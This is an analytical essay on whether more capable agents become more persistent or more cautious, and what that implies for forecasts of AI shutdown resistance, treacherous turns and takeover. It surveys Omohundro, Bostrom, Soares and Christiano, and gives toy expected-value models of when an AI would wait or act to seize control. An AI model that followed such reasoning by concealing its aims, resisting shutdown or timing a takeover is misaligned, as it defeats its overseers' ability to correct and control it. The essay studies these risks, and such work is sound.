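# Whether greater capability makes agents more cautious or more persistent

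## What the question asks and why forecasts depend on it

People who study animals, human psychology and artificial intelligence (AI) have all asked how an agent's behaviour changes as it becomes more capable, meaning better at achieving the outcomes it tries for. It might pursue its goals more persistently, or it might act more cautiously. The question matters to people who forecast the behaviour of advanced AI because they are making predictions about systems more capable than any that researchers can test, so they have to rely on some general rule about what else changes as capability rises.

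The rules people use to predict how more capable agents will act contradict one another. The computer scientist Stuart Russell, in *Many Experts Say We Shouldn’t Worry About Superintelligent AI. They’re Wrong* (2019), argued that a very capable machine will stop people from switching it off, even if it has no fear of death. A machine that pursues an objective and understands its situation will see that it cannot reach the objective once it is off, so staying on becomes an instrumental goal, one it pursues because it serves another. The psychologist Steven Pinker, in *Tech Prophecy and the Underappreciated Causal Power of Ideas* (2019), thought that scenarios of relentless, literal-minded machines refute themselves, because a machine clever enough to do enormous damage would also be clever enough not to misread its instructions so badly. In his view, a system told to maintain the water level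 behind a dam would not flood a town to do so, because intelligence includes weighing conflicting goals and working out what a speaker meant.

Pinker and Russell share a premise despite their disagreement. Pinker wrote that "being smart is not the same as wanting something," and so denied that clever machines would want to dominate anybody. Russell used the same separation against the roboticist Rodney Brooks, who had claimed that a program could not be smart enough to subvert human society without understanding the problems it was causing. Russell replied that the machine may understand those problems perfectly well and still disregard them if its objective leaves them out. His reply seems to apply to the dam as well, because understanding what the engineers meant prevents the flood only if the machine is trying to do what they meant. Pinker also argued that engineers would test such a machine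 before giving it control, but that is a claim about engineers. Part of the dispute is therefore over which kind of care greater capability is supposed to bring.

A language model is a program that has learned from a very large body of text to predict what comes next, and it writes by making such predictions repeatedly. Developers usually train it further by reinforcement learning, in which the model tries something, receives a numerical score called the reward, and is adjusted so that high-scoring behaviour becomes more likely. An AI agent is a language model connected to software tools so that it can act over many steps, for instance by editing a file, running a program and reading the error message. *The Hot Mess of AI* (Hägele, Gema and colleagues, 2026) points out that a language model is not an optimiser before reinforcement learning. Training has to make it act like one and also align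 it with what people intend. The paper treats it as an open question which of these two results will be more robust.

### Ability and inclination

From here on, capability means how well an agent can achieve outcomes when it tries, whatever it is inclined to try. Capability is hard to observe directly because an agent that fails may have lacked either the skill or the inclination to use it.

Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, built a measure to pull these apart. They define goal-directedness as the "propensity to use available resources and capabilities to achieve a given goal", and they compute it as a fraction:

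goal-directedness = (actual result − random result) ÷ (best result the agent's abilities allow − random result)

The difficult part is determining the "best result the agent's abilities allow". In one of the researchers' tasks, a language model has to build the tallest possible tower out of two blocks. The blocks are between 5 and 10 cm high, and the model can measure them only roughly, but as often as it likes. In a separate task, the model only has to estimate the height of one block. The researchers use the errors from that easier task to simulate the towers the model would have built if it had measured equally well when measuring was only the first step.

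In an invented example, two blocks picked at random make a tower averaging 15 cm. One model measures blocks well enough to average 17 cm, but it stops measuring too early and averages 16 cm. Its score is (16 − 15) ÷ (17 − 15), or 0.5. A clumsier model can average only 15.8 cm but reaches that average, so its score is 1. The clumsier model is more goal-directed, even though it builds lower towers. The difference between capability and goal-directedness matters for arguments about AI risk. *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case* (Katja Grace, 2022) sets out the usual argument that superhuman AI threatens human existence, which starts from the premise that such systems are likely to be goal-directed. Good performance on a difficult task does not by itself establish that premise.

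Researchers do not always separate capability from persistence. *Precursors, Proxies, and Predictive Models for Long-Horizon Tasks* (2025) lists persistence among the "precursor capabilities" for long tasks, next to dexterity and adaptability. That is sensible for predicting test scores, but it settles by definition whether capable agents are also persistent, which should be an open question. The opposite mistake is to conclude that an agent has no goal because it fails repeatedly. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) warns against this, since consistent failure may only reflect limited ability.

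Goal persistence means continuing towards the same outcome despite obstacles, distractions or the chance to stop. Psychologists sometimes measure it by giving people anagrams, a few of which have no solution, and timing how long they keep trying. Everitt and colleagues devised a similar test for language models, in which a tower of 15 blocks falls once it reaches a preset height and the model can then rebuild it or give up.

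An agent can be persistent without being goal-directed. A person who spends an hour on an impossible anagram is persistent, but if she could have worked out after ten minutes that the letters spell nothing, she was not making full use of her abilities. A language model may repeat an action because it has fallen into a loop, and Everitt and colleagues concede that counting repeated measurements cannot distinguish this from deliberate effort. Whether an agent seems persistent also depends on what it is judged to be persisting in. Someone who abandons a blocked road and finds another is still persisting in reaching the destination, but an observer who timed only the first road would record that he gave up early.

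### What people mean by caution

"Caution" is a looser word than "persistence", and researchers have attached it to things that have little to do with one another.

Inhibitory control is the ability to suppress an immediate response that would be counterproductive. In a common animal test, food sits inside a transparent cylinder, and the animal has to reach around to the side instead of pawing at the food through the wall. Michael Beran (2015), in *The comparative science of “self-control”*, objected to calling this self-control. He argued that self-control requires a choice between a lesser reward and a better one that takes more time or effort, and the cylinder offers no such choice. He added that self-control sometimes calls for more activity. In his example, a person works longer for more pay instead of going home early, which is closer to persistence than to holding back.

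Risk aversion is a preference for a safer option over a gamble with an equal or higher average payoff. A person who takes £50 over a coin toss for £120 or nothing is risk-averse. Neophobia is fear or avoidance of new objects, foods or places. A neophobic bird will avoid a full feeder because somebody has painted it. Abstention means declining to answer or act because one is unsure, as when a student leaves an exam question blank. A high score on one is poor evidence about the others. The bird may gamble freely among the feeders it knows, and the student may leave blanks only because wrong answers lose marks.

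The most important distinction for the forecasts is between prudence and restraint. Prudence is caution that protects the agent's own aims, such as avoiding a risky attempt that would probably fail. Restraint is holding back from acts that others have not authorised or that would harm them.

Suppose a teenager's parents have forbidden him to go out at night. At thirteen he tries the front door at nine o'clock, his mother hears him, and he gives up the idea. At sixteen he waits until the house is quiet and avoids the stair that creaks. One night he sees a light under his parents' door and turns back, but he tries again on Friday. He has become more persistent, because a setback no longer makes him give up, and more prudent, because he calls off an attempt that would probably fail. His restraint has not changed, because his parents' rule alone doesn't keep him indoors at either age.

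A parent who looked into the boy's room on the night he turned back would have seen him in bed, just as if he had decided to obey. To find out whether he stayed in out of prudence or restraint, his parents would have to go away for a weekend and have some way of checking what he did. If he was only being prudent, he would have much less reason to stay in with nobody there to catch him, whereas his reason for restraint would be unchanged. A test of restraint in an animal or a machine needs a similar situation, in which the forbidden act carries little risk for the agent, because both kinds of caution produce the same behaviour when the act is dangerous.

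Eric Schwitzgebel (2026), in *Humble Superintelligence*, describes something close to restraint when he asks for AI that is "humble, cautious, and multilateral". Such a system would seek other people's approval before acting, take a small step, and wait to see how they respond. Often it would not do what it thought best if that would be disruptive. His concern is the risk of unilateral action, not the system's own chances of success. When one agent can bring about an outcome alone, one dissenter in a hundred can impose it on the ninety-nine who think it worse, so the world is riskier if everyone acts on private calculation. Schwitzgebel thinks designers could probably build in this disposition, but he does not claim that intelligence would supply it. Leonard Dung, in *Is Superintelligence Necessarily Moral?*, argues that if intelligence and final goals are independent, nobody can assume that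 a superintelligence has morally adequate goals just because it is very intelligent.

### More capable than what?

"More capable agents are more persistent" can be a claim about different kinds of agent (such as chimpanzees and lemurs), different individuals of one kind (such as quick and slow learners among chimpanzees), or a single individual before and after it gets better at something. People easily confuse these readings, and evidence for one is often weak evidence for another.

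*Simpson's paradox in psychological science* (Kievit, Frankenhuis and colleagues, 2013) gives an example that bears on capability and care. People who are faster at mental tests also tend to be more accurate, but when any one person speeds up, they generally make more mistakes. This is a case of Simpson's paradox, in which a trend across a population reverses within its subgroups or individual members.

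In a hypothetical experiment with made-up numbers, a researcher tests three animals from each of three species. The researcher scores each animal on problem solving, then gives it a puzzle box that, unknown to the animal, cannot be opened.

| Species | Scores of its three animals | Minutes each keeps trying | Average score | Average minutes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1, 2, 3 | 5, 4, 3 | 2 | 4 |
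| B | 4, 5, 6 | 9, 8, 7 | 5 | 8 |
| C | 7, 8, 9 | 13, 12, 11 | 8 | 12 |

Among these nine animals, species with higher average scores persist longer, by four minutes for every three points. Within each species, however, each extra point goes with one minute less. Perhaps species C lives on hard-shelled nuts, so all its members spend a long time on difficult objects, while in every species the better problem-solvers notice sooner that the lid won't move.

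The table also doesn't show what would happen if one animal improved. If the middle animal of species B were trained until its score rose from 5 to 6, it might give up after seven minutes, like the animal in its species that already scores 6. If the training rewarded it for staying with a problem, it might go on for ten. Finding out requires measuring the same animal before and after training. Kievit and colleagues similarly recommend that psychologists state the proposed mechanism, decide whether it operates between groups or within a person, and intervene on individuals where possible.

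Full reversals are probably not typical. Kievit and colleagues cite a simulation in which reversals appeared in 1.67% of randomly generated tables, although real data have structure that random tables lack. Much more often, a trend shrinks or grows when one moves between levels. *Averting the Next Credibility Crisis in Psychological Science* (2022) adds that a pattern found by comparing people may not describe any individual's experience.

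AI systems do not fit this scheme well. Forecasters mostly want to know what happens as developers produce stronger systems, but each new model is a different agent, and its developers may have changed its size, its training data and the behaviour they reward all at once. Comparing large and small models from one family holds more of these factors constant. Giving the same model more time to reason is perhaps the closest equivalent to watching one agent improve.

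### The forecasts at stake

Four forecasts about advanced AI rest on generalisations of this sort. The first is that a system able to finish long and difficult tasks will also persistently pursue a wrong goal, steering towards some unintended outcome past every obstacle, including attempts to shut it down. Nate Soares, in *Ability to solve long-horizon tasks correlates with wanting things* (2023), calls such steering "wanting" in the behaviourist sense, whatever goes on inside the system. The second is patient concealment, which the Alignment Forum's entry *Treacherous Turn* describes. The system appears friendly while its operators can still shut it down or change its goals, and stops pretending once it can resist them, which requires prudence without restraint. The third is that weak systems with bad aims will make rash attempts early and give themselves away before they are able to succeed.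 Ben Goertzel's argument, quoted in *Treacherous Turn*, that a system with limited resources will find human values easier to acquire than to fake, supports this forecast. The fourth, from Hägele and colleagues, is that failures on hard tasks will be inconsistent and resemble industrial accidents more than the steady pursuit of a wrong goal. They expect this because, in their experiments, the longer the models reasoned and acted, the less consistent their errors became from one attempt to the next.

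## The argument that solving long tasks requires persistence

Two arguments support the forecast that a system able to finish long tasks will also pursue a wrong goal past every obstacle. The older one is about what else an agent would do to achieve a goal it already has. Nate Soares's argument, from November 2023, is about why an agent that can finish long tasks would have a goal at all.

### Instrumental goals

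In *The Basic AI Drives* (2007), the computer scientist Steve Omohundro argued that sufficiently advanced AI systems of any design will protect their goals and themselves, and gather resources, unless somebody explicitly counteracts these tendencies, which he called "drives". His example was a robot with the seemingly harmless goal of winning at chess. *AGI-08 Talk* (2009), the transcript of a conference presentation, explains that the robot will try to stop people from turning it off, for the same reason as Russell's machine. In *Rational agents have universal drives* (2013), he added that the robot would resist an engineer who tried to make it care about checkers as well, because it would then play less chess. It would also want money for chess tutors, and might rob a bank to get it, since nothing in its goal counts against robbery.

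In *The Superintelligent Will* (2012), the philosopher Nick Bostrom stated the claim more carefully. He distinguished final goals, which an agent pursues for their own sake, from instrumental goals. Achieving some instrumental goals makes success more likely across a wide range of final goals and situations, so many intelligent agents will probably pursue them. He disliked the word "drive" because it suggests an inner urge. He pointed out that people don't normally have a drive to file their tax returns, although filing them helps with many of their other aims.

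An agent has reason to keep its final goal because it is more likely to work towards that goal in the future if it still has it. This applies only to final goals. Bostrom expected an intelligent agent to change its subgoals routinely as it learned more, like a traveller who takes another road when the first is blocked.

The agent also has reason to keep running, but only to the extent that this makes success more likely. Suppose a robot's goal is for a garden to get water on Saturday. To use invented numbers, the chance is 90% if the robot is still running, and 20% if its owner switches it off on Thursday, since rain or a neighbour might do the job. The robot then has a reason to stay on. But if the owner means to replace it with a newer robot that succeeds 95% of the time, it has a reason to let him. Bostrom similarly thought that software able to copy itself might care little whether any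 one copy survives, and that keeping the goal was in a sense more fundamental than surviving.

Resources help with most goals, though Bostrom's strongest claims about them concern a superintelligence with no rivals and very cheap technology. An agent without those advantages may not find it worthwhile to acquire more. For an agent that has them, even a modest goal need not limit how much it acquires. If it maximises its expected success at making 32 paperclips, it could keep gathering resources to recount and re-inspect the paperclips, as long as no other action would serve the goal better.

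Bostrom thinks a more intelligent agent is more likely to recognise these reasons and act on them. A simple robot with the garden goal might not realise that the flower beds would go dry if it were switched off. A cleverer robot with the same goal would realise this, which would make it harder to switch off.

Both writers assume a good deal about the agent. Omohundro defined an intelligent system as one that tries to accomplish a goal by taking the actions most likely to accomplish it. He also expected such a system to make its preferences more and more consistent, because others could exploit it otherwise. The section on whether smarter systems behave less consistently examines that step. Bostrom assumed a final goal that extends into the future, together with skill at prediction, planning and choosing means. He listed exceptions even for such an agent, which might change its goal so that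 others will trust its promises, or because part of the goal takes too much storage. He also observed that people often seem happy to let their values drift, and that someone may decide to have a child while expecting to value the child in a way they don't yet.

An agent that meets these assumptions persists because it already had a lasting goal. The argument can't show that a capable system will have one. A language model that answers a question and stops may have no goal that requires it to stay switched on.

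### Soares's argument from obstacles

Soares was answering people who had noticed that language models didn't seem to want much, and who asked when those who had predicted goal-driven AI would change their minds. He claimed that this apparent lack of wants was more or less the same fact as AI systems being bad, in 2023, at long projects such as large and novel feats of engineering. He called the post "vague" and its point almost tautological, but the argument has several steps, and some are much more secure than others.

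To finish a long task, an agent has to bring about a difficult outcome in a large world that it only partly observes, and it will run into problems that nobody foresaw. In an earlier comment, Soares gave the example of biological experiments. A plan written in advance would need a branch for every possible result, and more branches for any new theories those results suggested. It would soon become too big to write down, so the experimenter has to see the actual results and then think again.

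An agent that keeps revising its plans needs to keep the same goal as it does so. If each surprise sent it after a different target, it would rarely reach the one it started with. So an agent that succeeds at long tasks keeps returning to the same outcome, which is what Soares means by wanting in the behaviourist sense. He borrowed an illustration from Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has long written about the dangers of AI. Nobody thinks that a blender wants to blend apples, but people might start to say so if it spat out oranges, crawled to the pantry, filled itself with apples and plugged itself in.

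When a task has many obstacles, a small increase in an agent's chance of getting past each one can greatly increase its chance of finishing. Suppose, for simplicity, that a task has 20 obstacles, that the agent must get past all of them, and that its chances at each are independent. Raising its chance at each obstacle from 0.9 to 0.99 raises its chance of finishing from 0.9²⁰, or about 12%, to 0.99²⁰, or about 82%.

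| Obstacles in the task | Success at 0.9 each | Success at 0.99 each |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90% | 99% |
| 5 | 59% | 95% |
| 20 | 12% | 82% |
| 50 | 0.5% | 61% |

An agent that gets past an obstacle on 90% of attempts could raise its success rate to 99% by trying a second time whenever the first attempt fails, if the two attempts are independent. Suppose a developer trains agents by reinforcement learning and rewards only finished tasks. On tasks with one obstacle, an agent that gives up after its first failure earns nearly as much reward as one that tries once more. On tasks with 20 obstacles, it earns about a seventh as much, so training on long tasks strongly rewards recovering from failures.

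This argument supports persistence during the task, towards whatever outcome earns the reward. Soares also claimed, with what he admitted was even less argument, that the agent need not end up wanting the outcome its developers trained it to produce. Natural selection favoured people who left many descendants, but people came to want good meals and admiring friends, and they later invented birth control. An AI system might likewise acquire a mix of aims that merely correlated with success in training. Soares wrote that by the time its developers notice, they will have built something that excels at getting round obstacles, and it will treat their attempt to shut it down as another obstacle.

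That last step depends on how widely the persistence generalises. An agent that has learned to recover from broken tools and failed experiments might treat an instruction to stop as another obstacle. Or it might treat the instruction as the end of the task, particularly if its training included such instructions and rewarded compliance. A later review that accompanies *Ability to solve long-horizon tasks correlates with wanting things* accepts the link between long tasks and wanting but denies that it settles the matter. The review suggests that the agent might also want to act with integrity, strongly enough to put that ahead of finishing its task when the two conflict, as happens in people. Or developers might manage to build the desire to finish the task so that it never makes turning on them look attractive.

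The reviewer thought that an AI can't complete long tasks without being persistent. An investor who complains that AI can't yet run a company is describing the same shortcoming that reassures people worried about AI risk, so fixing it will remove that reassurance.

Yudkowsky and Soares restated the argument in their 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. *Resources for Chapter 3*, on the book's website, summarises the relevant chapter as saying that an AI capable of impressive enough feats will tend to end up wanting things. "Wanting" still means steering reliably towards certain outcomes and implies nothing about feelings. This version covers more cases than the 2023 argument, because some impressive feats don't take long or involve many surprises. A program that predicts a protein's shape in one pass has no obstacles to recover from, so the 2023 reasoning gives no grounds for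 expecting it to want anything. The claimed link is also weaker. The summary says only that such an AI will "tend to" want things, whereas Soares had earlier called success at long tasks without wanting a contradiction, or at least an extreme surprise. Computational Complexity's *Computers Don't Want* (2025), a blog post about the book, accepts that a crafty AI bent on destroying humanity could do so, but focuses on whether people should reason about AI as though it had preferences at all.

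### Whether a prompt can control what the agent wants

Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, thought Soares had switched between two meanings of "want". If somebody asks a language model how to achieve X, it will suggest ways round the obstacles to X, and it will do the same for Y if asked about Y. If that counts as wanting, the user can change what the system wants by typing a different prompt. In Christiano's view, arguments about AI risk need a stronger sense of "want", because they depend on people being unable to control or test what the system wants.

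One of Soares's defenders replied that the post claimed only that solving long tasks correlates with wanting things, not that the wants would be hidden or uncontrollable. A system that wanted whatever its user prompted it to want would be very safe, but it would still want things. He thought people should first agree that long tasks bring wanting, and then argue about whether the wants will stay visible and controllable. I think this is a fair defence of the post's title, but it gives up the shutdown step, which requires the agent to keep wanting something after its users tell it to stop.

 

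Another commenter described how a system might finish long projects without wanting their outcomes. Suppose an AI agent works on a six-month project, and every hour a person rates how useful each of its actions looks. An agent trained on those ratings would try to take actions the person approves of, and it might not care how the project turns out. The commenter conceded that such an agent might perform worse than one trained on final results.

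A commenter in the same discussion made a related argument about the AI agents of 2023, which pursued long-term aims only because engineers had written the prompts and software that steered them. The commenter compared the model inside such an agent to a short-sighted employee whose manager keeps the long-term aim in view, and added that people could read the model's intermediate goals in its written reasoning. The commenter conceded that these points would no longer be reassuring if most of an agent's ability came from extensive reinforcement learning rather than from imitating people or from what engineers had designed. Developers have relied much more on reinforcement learning since then, so the concession matters more now.

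Christiano did expect more powerful systems to want things, but for a different reason. He argued that a system that earns high reward in many different situations is likely to want reward, or something that reliably accompanied reward in training. He thought this tendency grows with general competence and isn't specific to long tasks. He also thought Soares should already have changed his mind somewhat, because AI systems were doing longer and longer tasks without seeming to want anything. He asked for an example of a task that AI systems could not do until they wanted things.

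A defender offered an answer Soares had given earlier, which was to train a model only on text from before 1990 and see whether it can come up with later researchers' ideas about what a superintelligent machine should aim for. That would test original thought more than persistence.

### Turner's prediction

Alex Turner, another AI safety researcher, asked for predictions that could prove Soares wrong, and made some of his own. He expected AI systems to do long tasks, such as writing books with foreshadowing, without having goals that carry across situations. He expected most of their apparent agency to come from scaffolding, the software that prompts a model to plan, act, criticise its work and repeat.

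He gave a 70% chance that by 1 December 2025 AI systems could write novels that readers preferred at least half the time to a random novel from a typical American bookshop. The judges would be people who didn't know which was which, or language models that agreed with people often enough. If that happened, he was 85% confident that systems "basically as tool-like as GPT-4", OpenAI's leading model at the time, could do it. Together these imply about a 60% chance that tool-like systems could write such novels by that date.

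The date has passed, but even a clear result on the novels would not settle the dispute. Turner admitted that he didn't know how to define "tool-like" in a way Soares would accept. A defender of Soares replied that the definition was almost the entire disagreement, and that researchers would need many more scientific insights before they could give one. Turner answered that a bet needs only judges, who could rate how much a system seemed to want things. He also asked what Soares was looking at when he concluded that language models didn't want much. If Soares could tell this in 2023, he should be able to describe what a system that did want things would look like.

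Even if a language model has no lasting goal of its own, the model and its scaffolding together might pursue one persistently. For someone trying to stop the combined system, it makes little difference which part supplies the persistence.

### The chess program and the overturned board

Soares granted that chess programs show a limited kind of wanting, because a program that wins however its opponent moves is steering the game towards checkmate. One critic replied that if he flipped the board or refused to move the program's pieces, it would do nothing to stop him. On this view, either the program wants to win, in which case wanting implies nothing about behaviour in the real world, or it plans well without wanting. *Chess bots do not have goals* extends the objection. A chess program doesn't insist that it has won when its opponent makes an illegal move, and it doesn't seek out more games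 to win. Its training never rewarded such behaviour, so making the program larger or training it for longer would not produce it.

Omohundro's chess robot behaves differently from an ordinary chess program because he gave it a different goal. The robot values winning games in the world, which someone could prevent by unplugging it, while an ordinary program only turns positions into moves. A defender of Soares replied in much the same way, saying that the program wants to win within the space where it operates, and that its inputs and outputs don't include the table or the opponent's hands. He contrasted it with a system that knew a great deal about the world and had undergone extreme training never to lose at chess.

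The defender later admitted that he had specified this example badly, since such a system might not play at all. Another commenter agreed, and recalled a game-playing program that learned to pause *Tetris* to avoid losing. Heavy pressure to avoid failure can apparently produce an agent that won't start, rather than one that stubbornly pursues its goal, as the defender had in mind.

The chess program shows that an agent can persist against one class of obstacles and be indifferent to another. Its indifference is weaker evidence about AI agents that use software tools, because the files and programs they work with may include the controls people use to limit them. Whether the agents treat those controls as obstacles depends on what they have learned, and can't be determined just from the length of the tasks they can finish.

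### What METR's time horizons show

METR, a research organisation that tests AI systems, measures the length of task a system can complete at a given success rate, based on how long the task would take a skilled person. It calls this the system's time horizon. In *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026), METR estimated the horizon at 50% success as 3.5 minutes for OpenAI's GPT-4, released in March 2023, and 214 minutes for GPT-5, released in August 2025. By May 2026, *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* gave a figure of at least 16 hours for Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview. A correction in March 2026 had lowered the January values for recent models by up to 20%, which is small compared with the more than two hundredfold rise from GPT-4 to Claude Mythos Preview. METR considers measurements above 16 hours unreliable with its current tasks, so they cannot show how much further the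 strongest models of late 2026 have gone.

Being hopeless at long tasks can no longer explain language models' apparent lack of wanting. If Soares was right, the systems of 2026 should want things noticeably more than GPT-4 did. We can't tell from their horizons whether they do. In the illustration with obstacles, an agent with a 0.9 chance of getting past each one has even odds of finishing a task with six or seven of them, and an agent with a 0.99 chance has even odds at about 69. The second agent may have learned to try again after failing, or it may have become skilled enough to succeed the first time, and its horizon would be the same either way. A task may also take a person 16 hours because it is laborious, even if it holds few surprises.

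METR's measure also doesn't show whether Soares or Christiano is right, because it records success at assigned tasks. An agent that would drop the task as soon as its user asked scores the same as one that would resist. Telling them apart requires a change partway through the task, such as a new goal or an order to stop. Some experiments on how firmly language models keep to a goal include such a change. The incidents of 2026, in which AI agents got past limits that their developers had set, are relevant to the same question and happened outside such experiments.

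## The arguments that a capable agent will be careful

An agent that holds firmly to a goal may still have good reasons not to pursue it openly. It may be too weak to succeed yet, it may have something to lose, or the step that would make it stronger may also endanger its goal. Writers on AI risk have built an argument on each reason. Like Omohundro and Bostrom in their work on instrumental goals, they assume an agent with a lasting goal that chooses sensible means to it.

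### Waiting until resistance would succeed

*Nick Bostrom on the Dangers of Superintelligent Machines* reprints a passage from Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014) about an imagined future. In it, driverless trucks and military drones sometimes kill people by mistake. Engineers make the systems smarter, accidents become rarer, and people conclude that smarter AI is safer AI. A research team then tests a far more general system in a sandbox, a closed environment meant to keep it from doing harm. The system behaves better as it gets smarter, so the team lets it out, with disastrous results.

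The trucks became safer because their accidents came from errors of judgement, which intelligence reduces. The system in the sandbox may have behaved well because it could see that it would lose an open conflict. Bostrom's summary was that "when dumb, smarter is safer; yet when smart, smarter is more dangerous." He called the switch a treacherous turn, in which the AI cooperates more and more as it gets smarter, then strikes without warning. *'AI Alignment' Encompasses Competing Technical Priorities* (2026) describes this argument as one of the main reasons people worry about AI takeover.

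The system behaves carefully because it can detect signs that it might be caught, and a sandbox keeps those signs present.

Bostrom also described a treacherous turn in which the AI does not start out waiting for a chance to act. Its goal is to make its sponsor happy, and for a long time the best method it knows is to give helpful answers and earn money. Then it becomes clever enough to realise that electrodes in the sponsor's brain would work better. Before that, it had no harmful plan to hold back from, so it was neither prudent nor restrained, and a test for hidden plans would have found nothing.

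The case for waiting depends on what the agent expects to happen in the meantime. As an illustration with invented numbers, suppose that an attempt to seize control now would succeed with probability 0.3. An attempt next year would succeed with probability 0.9, provided that the agent's developers have not replaced it by then. Success is worth 1 to the agent, and failure and replacement are both worth 0. If *q* is the chance of replacement during the year, waiting is worth 0.9 × (1 − *q*). The agent acts now only if

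0.3 > 0.9 × (1 − *q*), which means *q* > 2/3.

The agent waits if the chance of replacement is 50%, because waiting is then worth 0.45, but it acts now if the chance is 80%, because waiting is then worth only 0.18. A more impatient agent, one that valued success next year half as much as success today, would act now whenever the chance of replacement exceeded one third.

*Formal Analysis of AGI Decision-Theoretic Models and the Confrontation Question* (Saklakov, 2026) models a similar choice and finds no role for waiting. The agent earns a fixed reward at every time step until people shut it down. At any step it can confront them, taking a one-off loss of reward to remove that danger for good. Suppose there is a 1% chance of shutdown at each step, and the agent values each step's reward 1% less than the one before. Cooperating is then worth about 50 steps' reward, and confronting people is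 worth 99 steps' reward minus the loss, so the agent confronts them if the loss is less than about 49 steps' reward. An agent that halved the value of each successive step would not confront them even if the loss were zero.

In Saklakov's model, an agent that is going to confront people does so immediately, because he assumes that confrontation always succeeds. In the example above, the agent waits because its chances of success triple within a year. An agent therefore makes a treacherous turn only if it expects its position to improve, perhaps because it will become more capable or because people will trust it more. If its overseers' defences improved just as quickly, it would gain nothing by waiting.

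### Whether rash attempts would give early warning

AI developers often replace their models with newer ones. A system that expects to be replaced soon has little to gain by waiting, and in the example its attempt would have a 70% chance of failing. The early-warning forecast relies on failures like these.

A system that acts for this reason accepts poor odds because its other prospects are worse. This is not a mistake, and a more capable system in the same position would do the same. A weak system might also act early because it misjudges its chances, believing the probability of success is 0.95 when it is 0.3. Greater capability should correct that error, so warnings from such errors would become rarer as systems improved, even if their aims stayed just as bad.

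According to *Treacherous Turn*, Goertzel expected warnings because a system with limited resources would struggle to fake good values, a scenario sometimes called a "sordid stumble". How likely this is depends partly on how common deception is, how complex human values are, and whether developers find it easier to train for ability than for good aims. If many tasks reward general ability, a system may learn to deceive competently before it learns to care about what people value.

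The forecast also assumes that an agent regards its own replacement as a total loss. Bostrom pointed out that an AI might expect its developers to give its successor a similar goal, and so be indifferent to being shut down. It might even deliberately malfunction in a way that reassured the engineers who examined it, so that they would trust the next system more. In the waiting example, an agent that values replacement at 0.3 or more never does better by acting now, however likely replacement is.

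The example also assumes that the agent's behaviour doesn't affect its chance of being replaced. Developers are presumably quicker to replace a system that worries them, which gives the system a reason to be careful. *Emergent Risk Awareness in Rational Agents under Resource Constraints* studies a related problem, in which agents must stop when their resources run out, and treats shifts towards both risk-seeking and risk-averse behaviour as possible. The threat of replacement could similarly make an agent bolder or more cautious, depending on whether good behaviour reduces the threat.

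Even if rash attempts occur, people may misread them. In Bostrom's story, many accidents happen, and engineers respond by building smarter systems. Engineers might mistake a failed attempt to take control for a software fault, or train the system out of the behaviour they caught without changing its aims. An absence of attempts would not be reassuring either, since neither systems with harmless aims nor patient systems with harmful ones would make any. AI agents did exceed their limits in 2026, but whether those incidents were warnings of this kind depends on what the agents were trying to do.

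### A safe share or a gamble for everything

In the waiting example, the agent gets nothing unless it seizes control. Shulman (2010), in *Omohundro's "basic AI drives" and catastrophic risks*, considered what happens when it has something to lose. He was interested in AI systems that could plausibly defeat humanity but could not be confident of doing so. He argued that Omohundro's drives are less threatening in such systems, because a lower chance of winning also weakens the motive to fight. What matters is how much the agent values cooperation compared with successful and failed aggression. An agent that maximises its expected utility, meaning the average value of the possible outcomes weighted by their probabilities, fights only if

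chance of success > (value of cooperation − value of failure) ÷ (value of success − value of failure).

If success is worth 1 and failure 0, the right-hand side is the value of cooperation. An agent with a 0.3 chance of winning would not fight if it could get 0.4 by cooperating.

If an agent can wait before acting, it must be offered more to remain peaceful. Suppose the agent in the earlier illustration can also choose never to act, and then enjoys the status quo for as long as its developers keep it. The table gives the expected value of each choice.

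| Chance of replacement | Act now | Wait, then act | Never act, status quo worth 0.5 | Never act, status quo worth 0.95 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0.30 | 0.72 | 0.40 | 0.76 |
| 50% | 0.30 | 0.45 | 0.25 | 0.48 |
| 80% | 0.30 | 0.18 | 0.10 | 0.19 |

A status quo worth 0.5 would prevent an attempt this year if the agent could be sure of keeping it, but not next year, when the chance of success is 0.9. The agent gives up on acting altogether only if the status quo is worth more than 0.9. Even at 0.95, it acts now if the chance of replacement exceeds about 68%, because replacement would take the status quo away. If its developers credibly promised that it could keep the 0.95 after they replaced it, it would never act.

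What it takes to provide an agent with 0.95 depends on its utility function, the rule that gives the value it places on each outcome. A risk-neutral agent values resources in proportion to their amount, so it would need 95% of everything it could hope to seize. Forethought's *Risk-Averse AIs* (2026) proposes training AI systems to value each extra dollar less than the one before. Its main example is an agent whose utility from wealth of *w* dollars is

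*u*(*w*) = 1 − e^(−0.01*w*).

This function rises quickly and then flattens just below 1. The agent's utility is about 0.63 at $100 and 0.95 at $300, and the resources of the whole universe can add only 0.05 more. In the waiting example, a secure $300 would therefore be enough to stop it from ever acting.

Forethought works through a harder case, in which the agent doubts that people will pay. The agent thinks a rebellion has a 50% chance of success and that there is a 51% chance people will keep their promise. It would cooperate if offered about $394, or roughly 10 cents a day if it discounts future payments at 10% a year. An agent 10,000 times less risk-averse would need about $3.94 million, or $1,000 a day, which might still be cheap for the work of a superintelligence. Too much risk aversion is also a problem, because an extremely risk-averse agent would choose a 99% chance of stealing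 $10 over a 51% chance of being paid $394.

Forethought accepts that the bargain fails once an agent is more confident of winning than of being paid. It hopes that weaker systems will take the offer and help people align the stronger ones that follow. So the caution in this argument comes from the agent's utility function, and greater capability tends to reduce that caution. The agent keeps the peace only because it expects to gain more by doing so, and the argument gives it no reason to hold back when it could safely rob someone.

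Promises are worth more when the recipient can enforce them. In AXRP's *Peter Salib on AI Rights for Human Safety* (2025), the legal scholar Peter Salib discussed letting AI systems whose goals partly overlap with people's make contracts, own property and sue anyone who interferes with it. Some critics of the risk-aversion proposal doubt that an AI hiding its scheming would take any deal, because it would have to reveal that it had been scheming, and training in caution might make it wary of that too.

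Experimenters have begun to test whether developers can produce this kind of risk aversion. In *Character Training for Risk-Averse Agents*, Dhoot, Pandey and colleagues (2026) wrote short first-person descriptions of a risk-averse character, with lines such as "I am risk-averse, not timid". They trained four language models to behave as if they had the description in front of them, using open-ended decisions about matters such as personal finance and charity. They tested the models on choices between gambles. In one, a model with $70,000 in the bank had to choose between an 86% chance of gaining $28,000, which the target character would choose, and a 78% chance of gaining $890,000. If either gamble failed, the model would lose the $70,000.

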